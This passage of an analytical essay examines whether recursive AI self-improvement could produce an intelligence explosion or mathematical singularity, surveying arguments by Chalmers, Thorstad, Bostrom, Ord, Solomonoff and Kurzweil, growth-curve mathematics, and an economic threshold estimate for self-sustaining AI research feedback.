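| Chip production | Robots and new factories make more chips | Long, since someone has to build the factories |
| Chip design | Better designs get more out of existing factories | Longer than the software loops, since a factory has to make the chips |
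| Pretraining, the main training run on a huge body of data | The next model arrives sooner or is more capable | Months |
| Fine-tuning, further training of an existing model | The model gains particular skills | Usually shorter than pretraining |
| Scaffolding, the software around the model, including its instructions and tools | The same model works more effectively | Seconds |

An explosion within hours would have to come almost entirely from the changes in the last row, and Ord doubts that it could. An agent could repeatedly rewrite its own scaffolding and might well gain something, but the gains would soon run out if the model inside stayed the same. The quick loops cover only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and the larger changes have to wait for training runs or hardware.

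The loops can also reinforce one another. *Levels of AI self-improvement* argues that modest gains on several levels could combine into a mild form of superintelligence, even with diminishing returns on every level. If five kinds of improvement each doubled performance and their effects multiplied, performance would rise 32-fold, which would be a very large one-off gain but not an explosion.

### What the "self" is

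In most of these loops, one model helps to train another and may itself stay exactly as it was, so nothing improves itself in the ordinary sense. A commenter in the forum discussion *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* calls this the easy version. In the hard version, a system changes its own architecture while keeping its memories and goals. *Recursive self-improvement is three different things* notes that many people mean only the hard version, in which a model understands its own workings well enough to redesign them. Nobody knows how capable a model would have to be to do that.

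In the easy version, the thing that improves itself is more like the whole company, with its staff, chips, data and tests. Before the current boom, a report from the Future of Humanity Institute described how AI research as a whole could speed up as its tasks are automated one by one, with no single machine at the centre. Good's argument still applies, but a company's improvement loop has more points than a lone program's where progress can stall or people can step in.

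In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is, but his main worry is how a self-improving system would judge which changes are improvements. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. That progress does not necessarily bring the other abilities that research requires, such as choosing a good question or knowing when to give up. Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound breaks down into noise. Ord uses the same example for a feedback loop that does grow. Both descriptions are accurate, because the volume rises while the speech becomes impossible to make out. An AI's test scores could likewise rise without any improvement in what the tests were meant to measure.

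Salvaggio's best evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could build the software for the experiments but did badly at the rest. They used feedback poorly and kept going when an approach had plainly failed. The experiment is more relevant than a coding benchmark because it tests open-ended research directly, but it covers only the models of that summer. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws the opposite lesson from mathematics. Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI already does well, in which great persistence turns up many easy gains. If much of AI research is like that, models may not need fine judgment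 to speed it up considerably.

### Assistance and runaway growth

Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes two meanings of the term from Clark alone. In the "maximalist" meaning, an AI designs its own successor without help, and in the "prosaic" one, AI companies become more and more productive. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* similarly distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology is a key input into its own production, from letting AI control the development of its successors.

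The futurist Ramez Naam divides AI self-improvement into five types. In Type 1, AI makes human researchers more productive. In Types 2 to 4, AI works with increasing autonomy, but each further gain still takes more effort than the last. In Type 5, returns accelerate until the loop produces superintelligence. Writing in September 2026, Naam thought that AI companies had made real progress on Types 1 and 2, since powerful models can already train and improve smaller ones. He saw no clear evidence yet of Type 3, despite strong claims by the Chinese company Alibaba, and none of Type 4.

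This scheme is useful because it separates autonomy from returns. An AI could do all of a company's research without human help and still be at Type 4, because removing the humans does not make the remaining problems easier. Naam expects autonomous self-improvement eventually, but doubts that it will lead to Type 5 without a major conceptual breakthrough. He also expects superhuman performance in areas where computers can check the answers, and thinks it has already arrived in games such as chess and Go. AI could become superhuman in these areas without broad superintelligence, which would be an example of Chalmers's correlation obstacle.

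### Thorstad's case against the explosion

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* is the most thorough philosophical attack on the idea that returns could stay high enough. He defines the hypothesis as three claims: the general intelligence of artificial agents grows through recursive self-improvement; this growth accelerates and stays fast for a long time; and it continues until there is a fundamental break in human history, with humanity's fate in the hands of machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to human level, but he disputes the claims about growth.

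He gives five reasons for doubt. The first is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Many quantities grow quickly for a while and then level off. In 1960, a model of world population fitted to past growth predicted an infinite number of people by 2026, but the actual number is about eight billion.

His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easy fish first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. He argues that using AI researchers would not remove this difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than the people working on them.

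The third is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the last tenth does not change, the whole process is only ten times faster. The fourth is physical limits, which chip makers are already running into. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new factories cost billions of dollars.

The fifth concerns how much extra computing power improves performance. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly linear gains. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it, an intelligence explosion would require hardware to grow even faster.

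Thorstad then turns to the two leading defences of the proportionality thesis. Chalmers supported it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single data point from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that the comparison confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent but did not design computers.

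Bostrom's defence uses a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further unit of improvement takes. Bostrom suggested several ways recalcitrance might stay low. A system could read far more data, run on better hardware, or, if it began as a copy of a human brain, improve quickly once the first copy worked. Thorstad finds these plausible but sees no reason to expect the improvements to continue all the way to superintelligence. Bostrom also suggested that a single clever insight might be enough, or that a system might at some point become good enough at general reasoning to improve itself rapidly. Thorstad says these last two suggestions only restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

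Bostrom also appealed to history. If AI has been doubling in capability every 18 months under roughly constant human effort, the same effort has been producing larger and larger gains. Recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, must therefore have been falling as capability rose. If AI then starts to supply effort too, effort rises while recalcitrance falls, and in Bostrom's model intelligence grows toward infinity within 18 months. Thorstad rejects both premises. He argues that doubling the number of transistors doesn't double intelligence, and that effort was not constant, since by 2014 doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about eighteen times as much research as in 1971.

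### How good the objections are

Thorstad is right that Turing and Moore's law are both very weak evidence for an intelligence explosion. His own argument that growth will fizzle out is less secure.

First, Thorstad asks for more than an intelligence explosion requires. Chalmers had already pointed out that the proportionality thesis has to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. If each generation improves by 10% and the target is a hundredfold increase, that is the 49 generations worked out above. Ord makes a similar point about runaway growth curves, which can describe a process well for a while even if it levels off later. World population grew enormously before it levelled off from its curve. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define an intelligence explosion as human-level AI leading "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity. That could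 happen even if growth stopped well below the level Thorstad argues against.

Forty-nine generations is still a long time for returns to continue without diminishing. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is just 5% smaller than the last, intelligence never gets beyond about seven times the human level. Small differences in how quickly returns diminish therefore matter a great deal, as Thorstad says.

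The fifth reason has a technical problem because chess ratings use the Elo system, which is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by about ten. So a steady rise in Elo is also exponential growth in the odds, as Ord explains, and neither description is obviously the correct one. This weakens Thorstad's claim that performance has grown only linearly, but it doesn't support the claim that intelligence has been growing exponentially, which also depends on the choice of scale.

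The bottleneck argument is stronger, though it concerns how fast the process could go, not how far. Even Thorstad's example allows a tenfold speed-up, which would fit five years of progress into six months. Chan and colleagues would call that an intelligence explosion. The physical limits are real too, but nobody has shown that they lie near the human level. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped just short of the highest possible intelligence.

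The remaining argument, the fishing argument, matters most. Ideas do get harder to find, but chip progress still continued for decades because companies kept hiring more researchers. Better chips did not themselves produce those researchers, whereas a more efficient AI could produce more AI researchers, because a company could run more copies of it on the same hardware. Progress can speed up if the research workforce grows faster than the problems get harder, even though each researcher achieves less. If the workforce grows more slowly than that, progress slows down, even if AIs replace every human researcher.

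The dispute is therefore about Chalmers's third premise, specifically the proportionality thesis. Thorstad accepts the first premise for the sake of argument and does not need to deny the second. His position is consistent with a machine somewhat more intelligent than any human, if its successors are only slightly better. Chalmers needs proportionality to hold only from the first such machine until superintelligence, but the histories of chips, drugs and chess programs do not cover that range.

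## Which kinds of growth reach a singularity and which do not

The dispute between Chalmers and Thorstad depends on the shape of a growth curve. Growth can slow down, continue at a constant percentage rate, or reach infinity on a definite date. Exponential growth, which most people associate with the singularity, continues at a constant percentage rate, so it does not reach infinity on any date.

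### The exponential curve has no knee

A quantity that doubles every year is 1,024 times its starting size after ten years and about 10^30 times after a hundred. It remains finite at every later date, but popular accounts often describe exponential growth as having a turning point. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) called this the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. He thought technology was just beginning to reach it.

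The blogger amitp (2005), in *Singularity is near*, objected that exponential curves do not have knees. Where the curve seems to bend depends on the scale of the chart. Suppose a quantity doubles every year for ten years, and the chart is just tall enough to hold the curve. Half of the rise comes in the last year, and the line barely leaves the bottom for the first five years, so it seems to bend sharply at about year seven. If the chart is rescaled to cover twenty years of the same growth, year ten drops from the top to a thousandth of the full height, and the bend moves to about year seventeen.

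Kevin Kelly wrote in *The Singularity Is Always Near* that Benjamin Franklin could have plotted exponential progress up to his own day, seen a nearly vertical line at the end, and concluded that the singularity was about to happen. Kelly called the singularity a phantom that appears whenever people look back on exponential growth.

Kelly also used Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity", which plots the time between major events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. The line stops about thirty years before the present. The writer Kevin Drum had extended it, which seemed to put the singularity at the present day. Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that by the singularity he had never meant a point of infinity, only something like the event horizon of a black hole. In the full reply, which Veneer Magazine printed with Kelly's essay, he called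 Drum's extension "utterly invalid".

Kurzweil was right about the extension. The chart's horizontal axis shows time before the present on a logarithmic scale, so each step to the right comes ten times closer to today but never reaches it. Kelly was also wrong to treat the chart's straight line as exponential growth. The line means that the gaps between events shrink roughly in proportion to the time left before the end date, so infinitely many events would occur before then. This would be a true singularity, but whoever draws the chart sets its date by choosing which day to count back from. Sandberg also notes that people have more information about recent times and that recent events seem more dramatic, so the gaps in such lists would appear to shrink even if nothing had sped up.

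Kurzweil agreed with Kelly's main point, that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but argued that the same doubling matters more at some sizes than at others. When the early internet grew from 10,000 to 80,000 connected computers in a few years, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew just as smoothly from 10 million to 80 million, and this changed ordinary life. Kurzweil's chapter also gives the example of lily pads that double every few days. The lake's owner goes on holiday after seeing that they cover less than 1% of the water, and seven doublings later they cover all of it.

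This defence is reasonable, but the suddenness in the lily-pad story comes from the size of the lake. To predict when exponential progress in AI will transform society, a forecaster has to know what level of ability would do it, and the shape of the curve doesn't show that level.

### One equation and three outcomes

Economists often describe growth that feeds on itself with the equation

dA/dt = kA^r.

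Here A is capability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r describes how strongly current capability affects the rate of further progress. If r is 1, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast. If r is 0.5, it improves about 1.4 times as fast, and if r is 1.5, about 2.8 times as fast. For AI research, r depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much adding researchers helps.

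Suppose that k is 1 per year and capability starts at 1. When r is 1, capability after t years is e^t. For any other r it is

A = (1 + (1 − r)t)^(1/(1 − r)).

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 1.99 years | 4.0 | 7.3 | 40,000 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |
| 10 years | 36 | About 22,000 | No value |

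The three curves stay fairly close for the first year, then separate because their doubling times differ. With r at 1, every doubling takes 8.3 months. With r at 0.5, the first doubling takes about 10 months, and each later one takes 41% longer than the one before. With r at 1.5, the first doubling takes 7 months, and each later one takes 29% less time than the one before. These times shrink fast enough that infinitely many doublings take exactly two years in total.

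The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised by how little it takes to produce this behaviour. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he wrote the exponent r as (n + 1)/n and found that capability becomes infinite at time n. An exponent of 1.5 means n = 2, which gives the two years in the table. With an exponent of 1.1, capability becomes infinite in year 10, and with 1.01, in year 100. The singularity comes later as r falls towards 1, but it still happens unless r reaches 1.

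Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, began with a model of computer research in which each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If a fixed number of people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If the computers produce the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, speed follows the curve −1/t, where t is negative and rises to zero at the singularity. This is growth with r equal to 2. Moravec noted that partway along, the curve "might be mistaken for exponential".

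He thought his starting assumption was too optimistic, because new ideas often make old ones obsolete instead of multiplying their effect. He still got a singularity with weaker assumptions, but not when speed rose only in proportion to knowledge. In a message quoted in *Re: Hans Moravec* (Hanson, 1999), the programmer Hal Finney doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, as well as "friction" from coordinating more and more computers and people.

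Friction prevents a singularity only if it increases with capability enough to bring r down to 1 or below. A constant rate of loss only delays it. If half of all research effort is wasted at every stage, k falls by half and the date at which growth becomes infinite is twice as far away.

### A test for infinity

The equation with A^r is convenient, but no law of nature requires progress to follow it. Ord therefore lets the rate of improvement be any function of capability, f(A), and asks how long the climb to infinity would take. A small gain of size dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the whole climb takes

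∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity.

If the integral is finite, its value is the time the system takes to reach a singularity. The rate f(A) also has to stay above zero at every level of A, or growth stops. With f(A) = A^1.5 and a starting value of 1, the integral is 2, as in the table. With f(A) = A, the integral is infinite, because each doubling takes the same time and a singularity would require infinitely many.

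The simpler equation leaves out a kind of growth between these cases, called double exponential growth. If f(A) = A log A, the percentage growth rate rises with the logarithm of capability. The integral is infinite, so there is no singularity, but growth is still much faster than exponential. From a starting level of about 2.7, capability is 15 after one year, 1,600 after two and about 530 million after three.

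| Rate of improvement, f(A) | Resulting growth | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | A straight line | No |
| √A | The square of time | No |
| A | Exponential | No |
| A log A | Double exponential | No |
| A (log A)² | Faster than any hyperbola | Yes |
| A^1.5 or A² | Hyperbolic | Yes |
| e^A | Slower than any hyperbola until the very end | Yes |

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that only hyperbolic growth leads to an actual singularity, and notes that people now use the word for any rapid takeoff. Ord's examples show that this is slightly too narrow. If A grows at a rate of A (log A)² or e^A, it also goes to infinity at a finite date, although its curve is not a hyperbola.

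The example of e^A shows that a system can be very close to a singularity and still have a small capability. If capability starts at zero and k is again 1 per year, it becomes infinite after exactly one year, but one second before that it has only reached about 17. The A log A system never becomes infinite, yet after five years its capability is a number with 65 digits.

Ord thinks that A log A could arise naturally. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number because more colleagues means more people to learn from, their combined contribution is proportional to A log A. He admits that only a narrow range of cases gives growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity. If the logarithm has any exponent above 1, even 1.01, growth reaches a singularity, while even small diminishing returns make it slower than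 exponential.

Kurzweil, the person most closely associated with the technological singularity, preferred this form too, and so did not expect a mathematical singularity. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to the same book, Kurzweil (2005) shows that any exponent above 1 leads to a singularity, but then rejects that result. He found it "hard to imagine infinite knowledge", given that matter and energy appear to be finite, and thought that the trends so far matched a double exponential. He justified the logarithm using networks. If the internet doubles in size, it becomes more valuable to each user but not twice as valuable, so he took that value to be the logarithm of the number of users.

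Kurzweil's reason for choosing the double exponential is weaker than his reason for doubting infinity. Finite matter and energy would stop double exponential growth almost as soon as singular growth. The A log A system above would pass 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, early in its sixth year. Sandberg raises a different problem with another of Kurzweil's models, in which the money and equipment available for computing grow at a fixed exponential rate regardless of knowledge. Sandberg saw no reason why better knowledge would not also increase those resources. If it did, even slightly, the equations would produce a singularity.

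### Growth in rounds

In all these equations, improvement is continuous, so every tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next. In AI development, a round of improvement can take months, so capability rises in steps. The difference hardly matters when the steps are very short, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, but when they last months it can determine whether a singularity is possible.

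If f(A) = A² and capability starts at 1, it becomes infinite after one year in the continuous version. If each round instead takes a year and the gain comes only at the end, capability is 2 after the first year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is double exponential growth again, but capability is finite at every date because only a finite number of finite gains has come before it. A faster-growing f would produce larger numbers, but they would still be finite.

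The only way to infinity is to fit infinitely many rounds into a finite time. Ord proves that a loop with separate rounds has a singularity exactly when two conditions both hold:

- **The Zeno condition.** The durations of all the rounds add up to a finite total. Ord names it after the Greek philosopher Zeno, whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a limited time.
- **The boundlessness condition.** Capability eventually passes every finite level if the rounds continue forever.

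Capability reaches a singularity if infinitely many rounds of self-improvement fit into a finite time and their gains add up to an infinite amount. If only finitely many rounds fit before a given date, capability on that date is finite. If infinitely many fit but their gains add up to a finite amount, capability stays below some ceiling. When both conditions hold, capability passes every level within that finite time.

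The durations can shrink towards zero and still add up to an infinite total. If rounds last 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, the first thousand take 7.5 years, the first million take 14.4 years, and the total grows without limit. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, starting at one year, the total never exceeds two years. The total can also be finite when the durations shrink more slowly than this. In Moravec's version, for example, there is a singularity if machines of the nth generation are n² times as fast as the first ones, but not if they are only n times as fast.

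A process that narrowly fails one condition cannot produce a singularity, however far it exceeds the other. Ord gives two deliberately extreme examples. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies capability by 2^A, where A is the capability already reached. Starting from 1, capability has 620 digits after 25 months, but there is never a singularity. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to capability, yet capability becomes infinite after about a hundred years. Halfway through that time, the system has completed about 10^30 rounds and gained about 70 points. No laboratory will ever run 10^30 rounds, so the theorem is more useful for ruling out singularities than for predicting them.

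If every round must take at least some fixed minimum time, there can be no singularity, however small the minimum and however large the gains. Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short, so he regards growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity as the default outcome of a strong loop. This kind of growth was a mathematical curiosity in the continuous equations.

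Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time, which is how long capability takes to double. Charts of AI progress usually report doubling time. In the example with yearly rounds, capability grew from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. Averaged over each round, the doubling time was 12 months, then 7.6, 4.3, 2.2 and 1.1. A forecaster who saw only the doubling times might conclude that a singularity was close, even though the generation time was exactly one year in every round.

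### Solomonoff's example

Ray Solomonoff, a physicist and early AI theorist, published one of the first mathematical models of an intelligence explosion. In Ord's simple version, computers double in speed every two years as long as researchers work at a constant pace. Then AI programs running on those computers take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years. The programs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point the computers are infinitely fast.

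In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and that the rate of this progress was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human or artificial. People would spend a fixed sum on artificial ones each year, and falling costs would make that sum buy more and more of them. If the first year's money could buy as much ability as the entire human computer science community, the number of computer scientists would become infinite in less than five years. With a tenth of that money it would take about 11 years, and with a hundredth, about 21. Cutting the budget by 99% makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback between falling costs and the rising number of computer scientists.

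Based on Solomonoff's guesses about costs, the 11-year period, which assumes the smaller budget, would start around 2025. He did not believe that anything would become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations stop being valid near that point, and he predicted only that the scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He compared the effect on society to receiving relativity, cars, nuclear power, lasers and computers all in a single year.

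Solomonoff's example depends on the rounds getting shorter and shorter. Suppose that no round can take less than a month, perhaps because someone has to make and install new chips. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, as before. The sixth would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month. After four years, the computers have doubled in speed six times, making them 64 times as fast as at the start instead of infinitely fast.

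| Shortest possible round | Speed at year 4 | Speed at year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Infinite | No value |
| One month | 64 times | 262,144 times |
| Three months | 32 times | 512 times |
| Six months | 16 times | 64 times |

Any minimum round length removes the singularity. Once rounds stop getting shorter, speed grows exponentially, at a rate that depends greatly on the minimum. With one-month rounds, speed increases about 4,000-fold every year. With three-month rounds, about as long as some of today's training runs, it increases 16-fold.

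World population, Thorstad's example of growth that levelled off, is a similar case. Larger populations produced more inventions, which supported still larger populations, and population size fitted a hyperbola well until about 1970. Sandberg reports one explanation, which is that the hyperbola left out the limits on human reproduction and that including them removes the singularity. People could improve farming and medicine faster and faster, but children still took years to grow up.

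### Infinite on one scale, ordinary on another

So far A has stood for "capability", with no specified measure, and some of these results depend on which measure is used. As with chess ratings, two people can look at the same AI systems and disagree about whether progress is exponential because one uses the logarithm of the other's score. That difference cannot make them disagree about a singularity, because if a score becomes infinite, its logarithm does too, on the same date.

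This agreement breaks down when one of the measures has a maximum. If an AI system makes a mistake in 10% of its tasks, and its developers cut the error rate by one percentage point every month, its reliability rises in a straight line from 90% to 100%. The same system can also be measured by the average number of tasks it completes for each mistake.

| Month | Reliability | Tasks per mistake |
|---|---|---|
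| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 8 | 98% | 50 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 10 | 100% | Infinite |

The last column is a perfect hyperbola with a singularity in month 10. The only notable change that month is that the system stops making mistakes at tasks of this kind. Ord compares this with what physicists call a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from how they measure something and disappears when they measure it differently. The best-known example is the infinity at a black hole's event horizon in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations. Physicists took decades to establish that it was only an effect of his coordinates.

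The best-known measure of progress in AI agents has a similar weakness. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human professional, that the model can complete at a fixed success rate. Ord argues that this score could in principle go to infinity if a model became perfectly reliable at the kind of computer work in METR's tests. The model could still be poor at learning on the job or having original ideas. Other systems might also be far better at the same kind of work, by solving much harder problems or using much less computing power. In practice, METR's tasks take people at most 16 hours, so the tests cannot detect an infinite horizon.

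An AI with unlimited computing power could solve many problems by trying huge numbers of answers, but only where there is a way to recognise the right one. Ord thinks such a system might still fall short of humans on problems with no clear way to grade answers. If so, computing efficiency could go through a complete singularity while general intelligence stayed finite.

A completed singularity of this kind would not break any law of physics, which slightly weakens the usual objection that nothing real can become infinite. It would also matter much less than the word "singularity" suggests. A long time horizon does not by itself shorten the next round of research, so a sharp rise in the time-horizon score is poor evidence that the self-improvement loop is approaching the conditions in Ord's theorem.

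### What the data can show

Each formula makes a definite prediction, so some amateur forecasters have tried to settle the matter by testing which one fits. After METR published its results for OpenAI's model GPT-5, the forum post *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* used the formula H = C/(S − t)^q, in which the time horizon H becomes infinite at date S, and concluded that it fitted better than an exponential. In *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than exponential model*, gjm pointed out that the first post had made the serious error of fitting the two curves by different methods. When gjm used the same method for both, the exponential fitted better. The first post's author accepted the correction.

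Pedersen, in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, fitted hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress and calculated a date for the singularity. The date came from the only measure that curved towards infinity. A hyperbola's formula includes a date at which its value becomes infinite, so fitting one to rising data will usually produce such a date whether or not the process would ever reach infinity. Picking the measure that curves most strongly makes the result even less trustworthy.

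Even with better statistics, the main difficulty would remain, because growth that reaches a singularity can be hard to distinguish from growth that does not. In the equation with A^r, with k at 1 per year and a starting capability of 1, capability after ten years is about 13,800 if r is 0.99, about 22,000 if r is 1 and about 37,600 if r is 1.01. Only the last curve goes to infinity, in year 100. A researcher who did not know k could adjust it to bring the curves even closer. Ord warns that measurements of AI ability are far too rough to tell them apart.

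Data also cannot show what happens beyond the range it covers. A system's capability, A, might grow at a rate of A² until it reaches 1,000 and then switch to ordinary exponential growth. Up to that point, its record would be identical to that of a system heading for a singularity. Slow early progress does not rule out a singularity either, because stronger feedback might set in later. Ord therefore treats an elasticity above 1, where a 1% rise in capability raises the rate of progress by more than 1%, as evidence for an explosion but not proof.

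A growth rate that keeps rising does not always lead to a singularity. Suppose some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, the measure would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would be more than a thousand times higher after a year but would never become infinite. The standard equation, applied to the same three months, would imply a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a particular date.

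Long records have the same problem. The economist Robin Hanson studied estimates of world economic output over two million years, which seem to rise ever more steeply. According to Sandberg, Hanson found that a few periods of steady exponential growth fitted the estimates better than a hyperbola, with doubling times of 224,000 years for hunting, 909 for farming and 6.3 for industry. On this reading, the growth rate rose in rare jumps and was roughly constant in between. A smooth curve through the whole record would hide the jumps and suggest a singularity that growth within each period would not reach.

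A finite record can still show whether growth on a given measure has been speeding up and which formula has best predicted recent results. Researchers can also measure generation times directly. These may be the most informative thing to track, because a singularity is impossible if they stop falling. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report them, especially for the main training run and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.

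He adds that a singularity is a poor threshold for concern. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up never increased again, the growth curve would keep its old shape, but society would have one year to adjust to ten years of progress at the old pace.

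## Whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself

The exponent in the growth equation determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but economists cannot get it from a chart of AI progress. They try to estimate it from how much effort goes into research, how much harder each improvement is than the last, and how much research benefits from better AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed attempts. The paper, by nine economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR, starts from a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995.

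### Research with and without AI

In the Jones model, the pace of progress depends on research effort, L, and on the level that technology has already reached, A:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1 − β).

For AI, A is algorithmic efficiency, so if A doubles, a company can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. The exponent λ describes how much more progress a larger research effort brings, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly each further percentage gain gets harder.

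If λ and β are both 1, the equation reduces to dA/dt = L, so a team of constant size adds the same amount of efficiency every year. That amount is a shrinking percentage of the total. To keep A growing by 10% a year, the team also has to grow by 10% a year. In general, the steady growth rate of A is the growth rate of research effort multiplied by λ/β, the return to research.

A large one-off increase in effort does not change this. Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, expects an automated researcher to do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a human. If λ and β are 1 and a company replaced its whole staff with such machines, A would at first grow 50 times as fast. But by the time A had risen 50-fold, its percentage growth rate would be back where it started. The company would have made a great deal of progress in a short time, but the acceleration would not have sustained itself.

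The burst fades in this example because the automated researchers never get any better. In practice, more efficient algorithms would produce more capable AI, and more capable AI would do better research. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to the Jones model and find that progress keeps accelerating, with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs, when

ε₁ + ε₂ × ε₃ > 1.

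Each ε is an elasticity:

- ε₁ is the percentage change in the pace of improvement when efficiency rises by 1% and the AI's contribution to research stays the same. In the Jones model it equals 1 − β.
- ε₂ is the percentage change in the pace of improvement when AI capability rises by 1%.
- ε₃ is the percentage change in AI capability when efficiency rises by 1%.

For example, if ε₁ is 0.2, ε₂ is 1.2 and ε₃ is 0.5, the sum ε₁ + ε₂ε₃ is 0.8 and growth slows down. If AI becomes more useful in research and ε₂ rises to 1.8, the sum is 1.1 and growth speeds up. The sum corresponds to the exponent r in the growth equation, except that it can change as AI improves.

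This condition does not require AI to replace every human researcher, and full automation does not guarantee that the sum exceeds 1. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, ε₁ alone has been well below 1, so the loop through AI would have to make up the difference.

### The 15% threshold

To apply the condition to real data, Cunningham and colleagues rearranged it into three factors whose product has to exceed 1:

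return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on AI capability.

Research effort here includes human researchers, AI researchers and the computing power that experiments use.

They chose a value of 1 for the return to research. According to a 2024 estimate, the algorithmic efficiency of language models was tripling each year. Staff numbers at leading companies and the supply of chips were also each roughly tripling every year, so each doubling of efficiency took about a doubling of effort.

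Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. In past models, each doubling of training compute came with a rise of about 4.5 points. The researchers assumed that doubling efficiency would also add about 4.5 points, since either change lets a company train a better model.

Nobody has properly measured the remaining factor, which is how much each point raises research effort, so they calculated how large it would have to be. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, and those points have to double research effort to produce the next doubling, which requires a rise of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from the older model to the newer one made its research 15%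 more productive.

The comparison figure of 9% is based on a 2026 survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. When Anthropic released the coding tool Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model, and a fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by slightly less than half, but it would have to double research effort for the feedback to sustain itself.

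The gap between 9% and 15% looks comfortable, but several of the inputs are weak:

- **Efficiency may be growing faster.** Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold a year when post-training and other improvements are included. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate.
- **Research effort may be growing faster too.** OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had risen 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort means a lower return to research, which raises the threshold.
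- **The fourfold figure is probably too high.** It is a self-assessment, and engineers made it about Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which over 16 points would be 2% to 4% per point. Even a true fourfold gain for engineers would raise total research effort by less, because research also needs computing power.
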